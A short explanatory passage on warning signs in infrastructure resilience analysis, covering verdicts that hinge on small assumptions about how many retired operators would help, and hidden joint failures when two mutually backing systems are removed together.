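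Another warning sign is a verdict that reverses when an assumption about people changes slightly. Suppose service after a removal would be 42 units if half of the retired operators answered the town's call for help, and 38 if a third did. The safety floor is 40, so the verdict depends on a guess about how many would help. Phoning them to ask would take little effort, although some who say yes would be away or ill on the day. If the uncertainty remains, the analyst should report that the plan may breach the floor.

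An estimate is also suspect if the analyst has never removed two systems together, because when systems back each other up, removing either one alone looks harmless. A drill can also test a joint failure if staff have to manage without both their phones and the controller.
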